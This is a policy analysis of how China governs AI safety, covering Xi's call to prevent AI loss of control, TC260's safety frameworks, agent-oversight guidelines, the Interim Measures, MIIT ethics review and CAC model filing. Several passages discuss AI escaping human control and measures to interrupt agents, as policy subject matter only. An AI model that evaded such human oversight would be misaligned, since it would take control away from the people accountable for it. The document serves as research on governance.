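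The second version was also more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures across the life of a system, including kill switches, a way to return to an earlier version of a model, and checks on third-party tools for vulnerabilities. The drafters were more tentative about grading risks. The CAC announced that they were "exploring risk grading methods". A week later, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies that sort incidents into four grades, from "general" to "especially major". The grade depends on the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. It helps a company decide how quickly to report a failure, but not whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

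In Shanghai, Xi asked the authorities to pay attention to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The framework uses the same two Chinese terms for inherent and derivative risks, so Xi's speechwriters may well have borrowed them. In Geopolitechs' summary, AI that escapes human control is a derivative risk, in the same group as job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Arcesati suggested that "inherent" could be a sign that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. Given the framework's categories, though, the word is weak evidence of concern about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), and Xi's use of *shikong* is better evidence.

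If Xi did borrow from the framework, the directive began as an idea from experts, who wrote about loss of control in 2024, before he adopted the term in 2026. The speech is therefore less of a surprise to the agencies that have to act on it, and the experts who had argued for the wider meaning can now quote Xi to reluctant officials.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the additions in an interview with state television that appeared in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The new version identifies risks from agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and from embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. Wen said this is because an agent's actions in software now affect the physical world. The drafters also called for stronger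 safety management of open-source models and their supply chains. Wen thinks the strictness of safety measures should depend on the specific risks found as the technology develops.

No version of the framework is binding. Wen says that 3.0 is "not mandatory", though regulators may use it as a guide when they oversee AI products. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out further binding rules after the Interim Measures. A developer can therefore ignore the framework without penalty, but the same ideas might later appear in a standard that regulators enforce.

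The CAC has gone a little further on agents. In May 2026 it and other agencies issued guidelines that call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page study of agents published by TC260. The study identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but its remedies include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These measures are specific enough for engineers to build, unlike a general instruction to keep AI under human control.

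### Plans for standards and a law

AI Safety in China reported that by 10 September 2026 the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. TC260 had written about both before, but the CAC, unlike TC260, can write binding rules. The warning still doesn't require developers to do anything, and it is useful mainly as a sign that the CAC accepts these risks as part of its job.

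State Security Minister Chen Yixin called the same month for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The dangers he named came from advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which he wrote could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. For Chen, *anquan* therefore includes defence against other countries' AI, and a Chinese developer might support that defence by building a more capable model.

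China has been slower to write a general AI law. AI Safety in China noted that the official legislative plans for 2025 suggested no rush. That autumn, China revised its Cybersecurity Law, following its usual practice of adding AI clauses to existing statutes. By August 2026, however, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, had told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

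In early November, Bloomberg reported on plans for AI safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises that report and related coverage. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government also planned to issue ethical guidance, monitor AI's effects on jobs, and hold regular reviews to remove outdated provisions. The rules were likely to apply to companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

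Standards that start at the development stage would be a real change, because they could apply before a company offers anything to the public. But the official gave no text or timetable, and it is unclear whether the standards would be mandatory or recommended. The announcement also came from the planning agency rather than the CAC. The planning agency's main job is economic growth, so if it leads the drafting, it will probably resist requirements that slow down developers.

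Scholars have already drafted AI laws for China. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model law in March 2025. The draft, which officials don't have to follow, would require licences for high-risk uses and protect whistleblowers who report, for example, that someone deliberately distorted a safety assessment. Later in 2025, Zhou and Zhang Linghan, who led a rival draft, published an article in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the companies that a law would regulate. They urged "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, citing the extreme risks of misuse of open-source models, and asked Chinese developers to give more evidence of their safety measures.

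### The dispute over "safety"

Foreign analysts disagree about whether all this shows concern about frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think it increasingly does. They read Framework 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and they see in it growing worry about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. They think the Party is still interested in censorship, and describe its focus on content as "unwavering".

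Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, warned in 2025 of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. He was responding to Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer's evidence included a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of those companies also contributed to the 2025 national standard on generative AI, which lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. In his view, the standard is a better guide than the pledge to what the companies mean by safety.

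Colville also asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's recommended some and steered the user towards official initiatives. The test was small, but its results fit his argument that political control comes first.

Colville's evidence shows what the state enforces, but it can't show that the state wants nothing else. A government can want models that neither criticise it nor help someone make a pathogen. He also wrote before Framework 2.0 and before Xi spoke about loss of control. With both included, Sheehan and Singer's reading of the leaders' stated aims fits the texts better than his.

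The wider meaning fits lower-level documents much less well. In September 2025 TC260 published Framework 2.0, which includes a principle of preventing loss of control. Seven days later it published the emergency guidelines mentioned above, which cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. They refer briefly to AI sharing hacking techniques, but not to loss of control or help with biological weapons. The same committee included the wider meaning in a document about principles but left it out of one that tells companies what to prepare for.

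Graylin's contacts at the 2026 conference went further than Colville and equated safety with control of information. Graylin concluded that Chinese officials would probably have little interest in proposals about loss of control and more interest in joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Graylin and colleagues also report that loss of control is gaining attention in some Chinese safety institutions. The CAC's warning about loss of control and biology came within two months of the conference, so his contacts may have described a position that was already changing, or the warning may have changed little in the agency's daily work. Zhuang's *Qiushi* article supports the second possibility because it deals mostly with familiar internet problems.

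Some official work addresses neither censorship nor frontier risk. Four days before Xi's speech, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities were building a benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident but false answers). These are ordinary product faults that companies have commercial reasons to fix anyway.

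The word *shikong* doesn't settle the matter either, because officials use it for quite different dangers. In the framework's main scenario, it means AI competing with humans for power. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 also warns of loss of control over weapons knowledge, where the danger is that people will misuse what a model teaches them. The May guidelines on agents mention "operational loss of control", which could be as mundane as an agent deleting the wrong files. Arcesati points to another meaning, based on an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech. The essay suggests to her that the Party wants human control to include preserving human judgement and power as people come to rely on AI. An agency ordered to prevent *shikong* can therefore choose the meaning that is easiest to act on.

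The central leadership now appears to want frontier risks addressed, but content control is much further along. It has binding rules, a list of prohibited outputs and an agency whose staff have done similar work for years. Xi has publicly backed addressing loss of control, and guidance describes the risk in detail. A developer that tests only for political content is falling short of what the leadership asked for in 2026, even if it breaks no rule.

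### The demand for rapid development

In every text where the central leadership asks for safety, it also asks for growth, usually first. At the April 2025 session, Xi called for breakthroughs in basic research and self-reliance in advanced chips and software, and promised tax incentives, government procurement, financing and help with training talent. Officials could start spending money on this support immediately, but someone still had to design the laws and systems he asked for on safety. In Shanghai, the first of his four points was about openness and innovation and the second was about risk, according to Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governance* (2026).

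The balance between developing AI and controlling it has shifted before. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. From 2017 to early 2020, the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. The economy then recovered from the first lockdown and Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, so from 2020 to late 2022 the leadership cracked down on technology companies and the CAC wrote its first rules on algorithms. Then ChatGPT appeared while growth was slumping, and regulators softened their draft of the Interim Measures after companies and scholars objected.

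DeepSeek's success in early 2025 complicated the pattern. Chinese leaders became more confident about AI while the wider economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan say these two pressures had not conflicted since 2017. Their theory therefore gives no clear prediction for the years that followed. Xi's speech fits the part of the theory about confidence. In the DigiChina collection, Lu similarly argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and are paying more attention now that the models are approaching the frontier. But Xi also used his speech to renew his support for open-source AI, despite the risk that anyone can modify a model once its weights are public.

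Chinese officials usually deny that growth and safety conflict, and they are partly right, since a model that leaks customers' data is both unsafe and bad for business. The two aims do conflict when a developer would have to delay a strong model for months to find out whether it could help with a biological attack, or withhold its weights because of the test results. Xi has not said which aim should give way in such a case, so officials below him have to guess. They know they can show a superior growth much more easily than they can show that they prevented an accident.

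## Following a directive through the ministries

When Xi asks for AI that stays under human control, at least seven central bodies can claim part of the job, and none can give orders to the others. Officials in each body tend to interpret the request in terms of the work they already do. The table below shows what they generally want and what they can make a developer do, based mainly on the mandates in Asia Society's roadmap.

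| Body | What its officials mainly want from AI policy | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Control of information; secure data | Security assessments, filings and corrections for AI services offered to the public |
| MIIT | A strong AI industry with common technical standards | Compliance with industry rules, including ethics review since 2026 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Growth, investment and computing infrastructure | Little about a model's safety, though it influences other agencies' rules |
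| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and innovation | Terms for the research it funds |
| Ministry of Public Security, the police | Protected networks; less cybercrime | Network security measures; criminal investigations |
| Ministry of State Security | Defence against spies and foreign attacks | Investigations of threats to state security |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | A Chinese role in writing international rules | Nothing from a developer at home |

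Besides the separate reporting lines to Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, another runs from MIIT to Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who handles industry and state-owned assets. The NDRC is formally in Ding's portfolio, though another vice-premier, He Lifeng, still has a network there.

The NDRC has gained influence over AI since 2022. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describe its attempts to have new regulations checked for their effects on the economy and business confidence. An NDRC official who thinks a safety rule will scare off investors can use such a check to object before the rule takes effect. The NDRC mostly lacks technical knowledge of frontier models, but officials don't need it to make this objection.

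The science ministry raised the issue of human control of AI early, but it has little power over companies. In 2021, five years before Xi's speech in Shanghai, an expert committee connected to the ministry published ethical norms under which humans should keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it. But Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) notes that the ministry did not sign either of the first two binding rules on algorithms. The ministry deals with research, and those rules were about online products.

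The police and the state security ministry have enforcement powers and strong cyber expertise. They have an obvious reason to care about models that help hackers, and a less obvious one to care about models that help someone make a pathogen. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad on AI risks, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct domestic agencies. A promise Chinese diplomats make at a summit therefore has no effect on DeepSeek until one of those agencies adopts it.

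### The Interim Measures, from draft to final text

The rule on generative AI is the best-documented case of a safety demand passing through this system. The CAC finished a rule on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and CAC officials decided that a rule written for deepfakes was inadequate for chatbots. They published a new draft in the CAC's name alone on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final text in July.

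| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| The model's answers | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output, correct the model and report to regulators, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
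| Coverage | Not limited to services for the public | Only services for the public in mainland China |
| Legal basis | Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information | The same three, plus the law on scientific and technological progress |

The changes to the first two duties matter most for developers. Under the draft, a chatbot that invented a single fact would have broken the rule, and nobody knew how to build one that never did. Under the final text, a company has to show that it took effective measures. Compliance therefore depends on whether the company did enough rather than whether the model made a mistake, and regulators can define what counts as enough later, in technical standards.

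The final text also gives much more weight to development, as Zou and Zhang (2025) show in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. In the translated *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), Article 3 commits the state to giving development and *anquan* equal attention and to supervising AI in an "inclusive, prudent" way. Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI across industries, Article 6 promotes shared computing power and public training data, and Article 16 calls for regulators to supervise in ways compatible with innovation. A company could not sue to enforce these provisions, but an official who prefers a lenient reading can now cite them.

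The political controls changed little. Providers still have to uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Article 9 makes providers responsible for what their models generate, as if they had written it themselves. Zou and Zhang point out that no earlier Chinese rule had treated AI providers as content producers, and some Chinese commentators thought the burden was too heavy. Providers also still must not infringe intellectual property in training, although developers who scrape millions of websites can hardly be sure they comply.

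Several groups pressed for a softer text. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes, according to Singer and Sheehan. Some scholars used the idea of *anquan* to argue against the draft. Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically, and Zhang Linghan used a Party phrase meaning roughly that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The weak economy at the time helped their case.

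It is harder to say who changed which clause. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) had to infer the likely content of the comments from public statements by companies and lawyers. The dates help only a little. The CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, but the heads of the seven agencies did not sign until 10 July. Most of the softening may have happened inside the CAC in those 13 days, or the other six agencies may have won further changes in the following seven weeks.

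The CAC had also drafted its two earlier rules alone and then added other agencies as signatories, three for recommendation algorithms and two for deep synthesis, so the number of signatures on the 2023 rule is weaker evidence than it seems. Sheehan explains that co-signatories give a rule wider support in the bureaucracy and more people to enforce it. The NDRC had signed neither earlier rule, but in 2023 it was listed second, ahead of the police and MIIT. Signature order is one measure of influence in Chinese government, so Singer and Sheehan take the NDRC's position as a sign that it had become a rival to the CAC.

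The result fits Lieberthal's expectation that officials bargain over tangible resources and much less over ideology. Officials relaxed the duties that threatened to hold back an industry but kept the political ones. The CAC's 2026 rule on AI companions followed the same pattern, according to AI Safety in China. Between the draft and the final version, regulators narrowed its scope and replaced a requirement that a human take over in a crisis, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts, with a looser duty to intervene. But they made the protection of children stricter and banned virtual partners for minors. Companies are more likely to get relief from a duty that is expensive to meet at scale than from one the leadership cares about.

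The softer Interim Measures may have done as much as the draft would have. The CAC's earlier rule on recommendation algorithms had told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. A ban on all false statements would have been clear but impossible to obey, so regulators would have had to ignore most violations and punish a few. The weaker duty at least gave engineers something they could do. Neither version required developers to test their models for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, so lobbyists are not to blame for that omission.

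Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, goes further and argues that the top leaders have not been the main source of China's AI rules. In his account, Xi sets a direction, and mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers supply the content. A magazine article about exploited delivery riders led to protections for workers in the rule on recommendation algorithms. Tencent persuaded regulators to use "deep synthesis" in place of the more alarming "deepfakes". Both cases fit Mertha's finding about dams, that outsiders won by attaching their cause to something officials already wanted. However, Sheehan was writing two years before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control, and he noted that Xi does dictate policy on subjects that strongly interest him.

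### MIIT's ethics rules and safety benchmark

In 2026 MIIT led two projects close to the CAC's remit. Under one, MIIT and nine other bodies issued trial rules on ethics review on 2 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) dates the preceding consultation to August 2025. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, or pay an outside service centre to do it. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy.

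Three kinds of project need a further review by outside experts, as an explainer in China Electronics News sets out:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee or service centre makes the final decision after considering their opinion. After that, it must normally check on the project at least every six months. Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry above them for the expert review, while everyone else applies to local authorities. Local officials in Zhejiang or Beijing therefore apply an MIIT-led rule to DeepSeek or Moonshot, just as local officials do with the CAC's rules.

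The second item on the list closely resembles the CAC's test for which services must go through its filing system, so a company building a chatbot could have to complete both the filing and the ethics review. The filing requirement applies when a company offers a service to the public, while the ethics review applies during research and development, a stage the Interim Measures left uncovered. The new rules add only limited oversight there, because the first reviewer is usually the developer's own committee. The third item comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it covers systems meant for particular risky settings and might not apply to a general-purpose model still in the laboratory.

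The CAC, under its Party name, co-wrote the draft that CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, so MIIT did not take this work from it. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (Geopolitechs, 2026) traces the new rules to opinions on the ethics of science that the Party and the State Council issued in 2022. The science ministry had written the first draft of those opinions, so if any agency lost influence, it was that ministry. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called the new rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the older system.

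Unlike the Interim Measures, the ethics rules became slightly stricter after consultation. The draft asked institutions to set up committees "where conditions permit", and the final text dropped that phrase. It also barred a service centre from conducting both the initial and the expert review of the same project. One possible reason for the stricter rules is that industry had less to fear from a process it would largely run itself.

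Much depends on details that MIIT's own institutes will write. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, plans to work with another standards institute on supporting standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills. CAICT has also said it may open a review centre, where it would sell or provide reviews under standards it helped write. In May MIIT began a pilot in provinces with national AI industry zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). This is Heilmann's "point to surface" method, except that the national rule came before the local experiments.

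The second project is the safety benchmark announced in July. An MIIT-led research institute for industrial information security invited companies and experts to help build it, and said existing frameworks could not meet current needs. Chen lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The test will combine automated attacks on a model with human checks and cover 31 risks in five categories.

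The CAC already has a list of about that length in the 2025 national standard on generative AI, which also has 31 main risks. If MIIT's institute is using the same list, it is building a better test of what the CAC already requires, and developers would benefit from having one set of risks to address. If it has drawn up its own, developers may face two official definitions of a safe model. Either way, none of the six dimensions is obviously about biological misuse or loss of control. "Value alignment" could include getting a model to follow its developers' intentions, but in an official Chinese test it could just as easily mean socialist values.

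The ethics rules mostly complete the CAC's work, while the benchmark is more likely to duplicate it. There is less evidence so far of open competition between the CAC and MIIT. In 2023 Sheehan predicted that MIIT would take a larger role as regulation moved from online content to industrial uses of AI. That shift has begun, and the CAC has not given up anything important.

### Skill in one place and power in another

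MIIT's institutes can test models, but tests are of limited use if developers don't have to submit their models or act on the results. The Chinese bodies that know frontier models best cannot demand access to them, while those that can give orders lack the specialists to evaluate them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in the United States too, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

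In November 2025, CAICT published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to another issue of AI Safety in China. This was serious work on a frontier risk, but anyone could already download the models, so CAICT needed no permission to test them and was too late to prevent their release.

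Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own large models, has more technical depth. In the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo calls it perhaps the most capable institution in China for evaluating frontier systems. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks, and its engineers understand what outsiders miss when they can only prompt a finished product. A thorough evaluation may require earlier versions of the model, data on its internal activity, and knowledge of how safety training changed it. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand any of this from Alibaba or DeepSeek before a release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The companies could also fairly object to giving the laboratory this access, because it builds competing models.

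The CAC had to learn about the technology on the job. When its staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, before mid-2023, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies resorted to metaphors. The CAC has since gained experience and can call on the national computer emergency response centre. But most of that experience is in judging models' political output, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

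The gap is narrower for public services than Asia Society's account suggests. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and must give regulators technical support. The article also requires secrecy from outside institutions that take part in security assessments, so its drafters evidently expected regulators to use them. The CAC could probably already bring Shanghai AI Laboratory into an inspection, but it could not use this article to inspect a model that a company has never offered to the public.

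The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, rather than a single body with both technical skill and authority. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. It does not test models, although several members do. Its Chinese name describes it more accurately than the English one, because it ends in "research network" and puts development before safety.

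CnAISDA's history helps explain why it is a network. During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become the national safety institute, and some set up websites that made it look as though they already were. Forming a network let the government avoid choosing among them. The network also includes an industrial development institute under MIIT that had done little on AI safety, possibly to represent pro-growth interests. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim official backing, but Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how it relates to the government. CnAISDA gives well-connected scientists who worry about catastrophic risks a better platform, which may well help them influence policy, but it does not give them the right to see unreleased models.

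### Blurred ownership or a division of labour

Asia Society sees this arrangement as a familiar weakness of Chinese government. Frontier AI affects growth, ideology, security and diplomacy at once, so many institutions can claim a role and none is clearly responsible. Within China, Zhou Hui, who led one of the draft AI laws, similarly criticizes poor coordination and unclear authority. He wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development of an AI system in an extreme case. That would give one body the power to stop a project, though the State Council would still need someone to tell it when to act.

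Triolo came back from Shanghai with a more favourable view. He thinks foreigners have spent too long asking where China's safety institute is, because Beijing often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors and biotechnology, through overlapping bodies. He also sees institutions specialising within AI safety, with Shanghai AI Laboratory building the tools for testing models while Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on which risks to test for and how to fit them into policy. He thinks the main remaining task is to combine these strengths into a trusted national evaluator.

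The two readings partly overlap. Asia Society itself describes the system as "fragmented by design", because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders so that none of them controls all of it. A system designed to balance politicians can still be bad at stopping a dangerous release. Triolo's evidence is mostly about researchers, who are dividing up the work. Much less of it concerns the ministries, where the researchers do not yet have any power.

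The clearest evidence for Triolo's reading would be a rule that names an evaluator and requires developers to give it access before release. Another would be a known case in which a bad test result delayed or changed a model. Merging MIIT's benchmark and the CAC's standards into a single test would also support his reading, because agencies that are dividing labour have no reason to keep two. If each agency instead keeps publishing its own framework, and companies choose the easiest, Asia Society is right.

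Another test of the division of labour is whether every risk has a body responsible for it. Someone should be checking, for example, whether a model can help make a biological weapon. TC260's framework lists that danger, but CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss it, even though CAICT's president had earlier stressed its importance. The same report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term. Xi has since raised loss of control himself, so CAICT's next report should show whether that changed its priority. The safety standards that an NDRC official described in November 2026 will be a harder test, because writing rules for the development stage means deciding who may examine an unfinished model and who can order a company to stop.

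## Getting a public model through filing

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public makes two filings with the CAC. In algorithm filing, it enters its algorithm in a national registry. In what lawyers call large-model filing, it puts the model through a longer and more demanding review. The Chinese term for both is *beian* (备案), which means placing something on record with an authority. English-language accounts often merge the two, which makes algorithm filing sound more demanding than it is and large-model filing sound less so. The process turns the central leadership's request for safe AI into a list of 31 risks and a pass mark of 90%.

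### Algorithm filing

The CAC introduced algorithm filing in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. In 2023 it extended the requirement to AI-generated media and then to generative AI services. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". No rule defines either phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the requirement covers every AI service open to the public in China.

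Companies complete the whole procedure on a CAC website. A company first submits its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and proof that the latter works there. It then describes the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture and risk controls, and links it to a product. For each product, the company must state how users reach the algorithm, how many people use it each month and how it protects children.

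The main document is a safety self-assessment, which the company writes on one of seven CAC templates for different kinds of algorithm. A company that recommends videos has to explain how it keeps the content diverse, while one that dispatches delivery riders has to explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions. A chatbot provider has to cover model security, data security and content control. Companies that supply a generative model to other businesses use a template without the part on content, so one model can have two entries. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu, which filed its Ernie model once for its consumer products and once for business customers.

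Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers about filing between April and June 2024. The lawyers generally saw algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. The CAC checks the submission online and does not test the algorithm.

The CAC keeps most of what a company submits private. It publishes the names of the algorithm, the company and the product, the algorithm's type and purpose, a filing number, and a short explanation in plain language. It releases these in batches as Word documents, so searching the registry requires downloading the files and combining them by hand. Companies have ten working days to report any change to the filed information. A provider that shuts down a recommendation service has twenty working days to cancel its entry.

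### Large-model filing

A company whose product only recommends or ranks content can stop there. A company with a public generative model goes on to large-model filing, which starts in its home province. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to filing in the city of Guangzhou, sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form calls for.
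3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it is satisfied, it sends the application to the CAC in Beijing. If not, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model, and applies again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. The company then receives a filing number or has to start the filing again.

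The filing documents include the safety assessment, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the questions for testing the model. The company also has to describe its training data and its system for checking content.

The company gives officials one kind of test account that runs through its content filter, as a customer's account would, and another that bypasses the filter. Officials can then see whether the model itself avoids forbidden subjects or whether the filter is blocking them.

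Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices test models, while others said these offices just forward documents to Beijing. Some lawyers also said the CAC had handed tests to outside agencies. According to the Guangzhou guide, the province tests the model before Beijing does its own review, but practice may differ elsewhere.

No official document lists what the testers ask. Many of the questions concern politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which relays a Financial Times report from July 2024. Officials also examine training data and safety processes. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication that summarised the same report, describes a Hangzhou company whose model failed the first round. The company never learned why, and passed after months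 of "guessing and adjusting". Applicants in Guangdong may have to guess less, because under the Guangzhou guide they are expected to make changes based on the provincial office's feedback.

The review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 filing records. That is a long time for companies that release new models every few months.

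One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company whose filing is refused hasn't really failed, because it can adjust the model and try again, though some companies may keep repeating this for a long time. Until the model passes, the company cannot lawfully offer it to the public in mainland China, and launching anyway can lead to removal from app stores or a fine. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't count the applicants that gave up. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 large models had completed filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

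### Practice ahead of the law

Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of large-model filing, meaning the repeated consultations and tests with the local office. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and to complete algorithm filing under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The article doesn't mention test accounts, provincial testing or a decision in Beijing. The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after it launches a service. For chatbots, the CAC has in effect moved the decision from after launch to before it without changing those rules.

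The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes filing as ordinary enforcement of the Interim Measures, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services. It has a reasonable argument, since the measures require a security assessment and officials need some way to check it. But when large-model filing began in 2023, lawyers were unsure enough about its legal status to call it "security assessment 2.0", after a 2018 assessment for new technologies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and formal law might follow.

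The weak legal basis gives officials a lot of freedom. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either decision and no pass mark for the officials' own tests, so a company that thinks the provincial office is being unreasonable has little text to cite against it. Little in the text would stop an office from asking a chatbot about biological weapons, either.

### Turning safe content into numbers

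The numbers for the company's own assessment come from TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation. The standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation. Although it is a recommended standard, Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

The standard defines unsafe content through a list of 31 risks in five groups.

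| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering someone's health |
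| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

Developers begin with the training data. They must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups in the table. They check again after collection and then filter everything they have kept.

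An assessor tests the filtered data in two ways. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The software threshold is probably higher because keywords and automatic classifiers miss some problems.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If one item in 100,000 contained instructions useful for making a weapon, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 would contain no such items is (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000, or about 96%. The data could easily pass while containing thousands of them.

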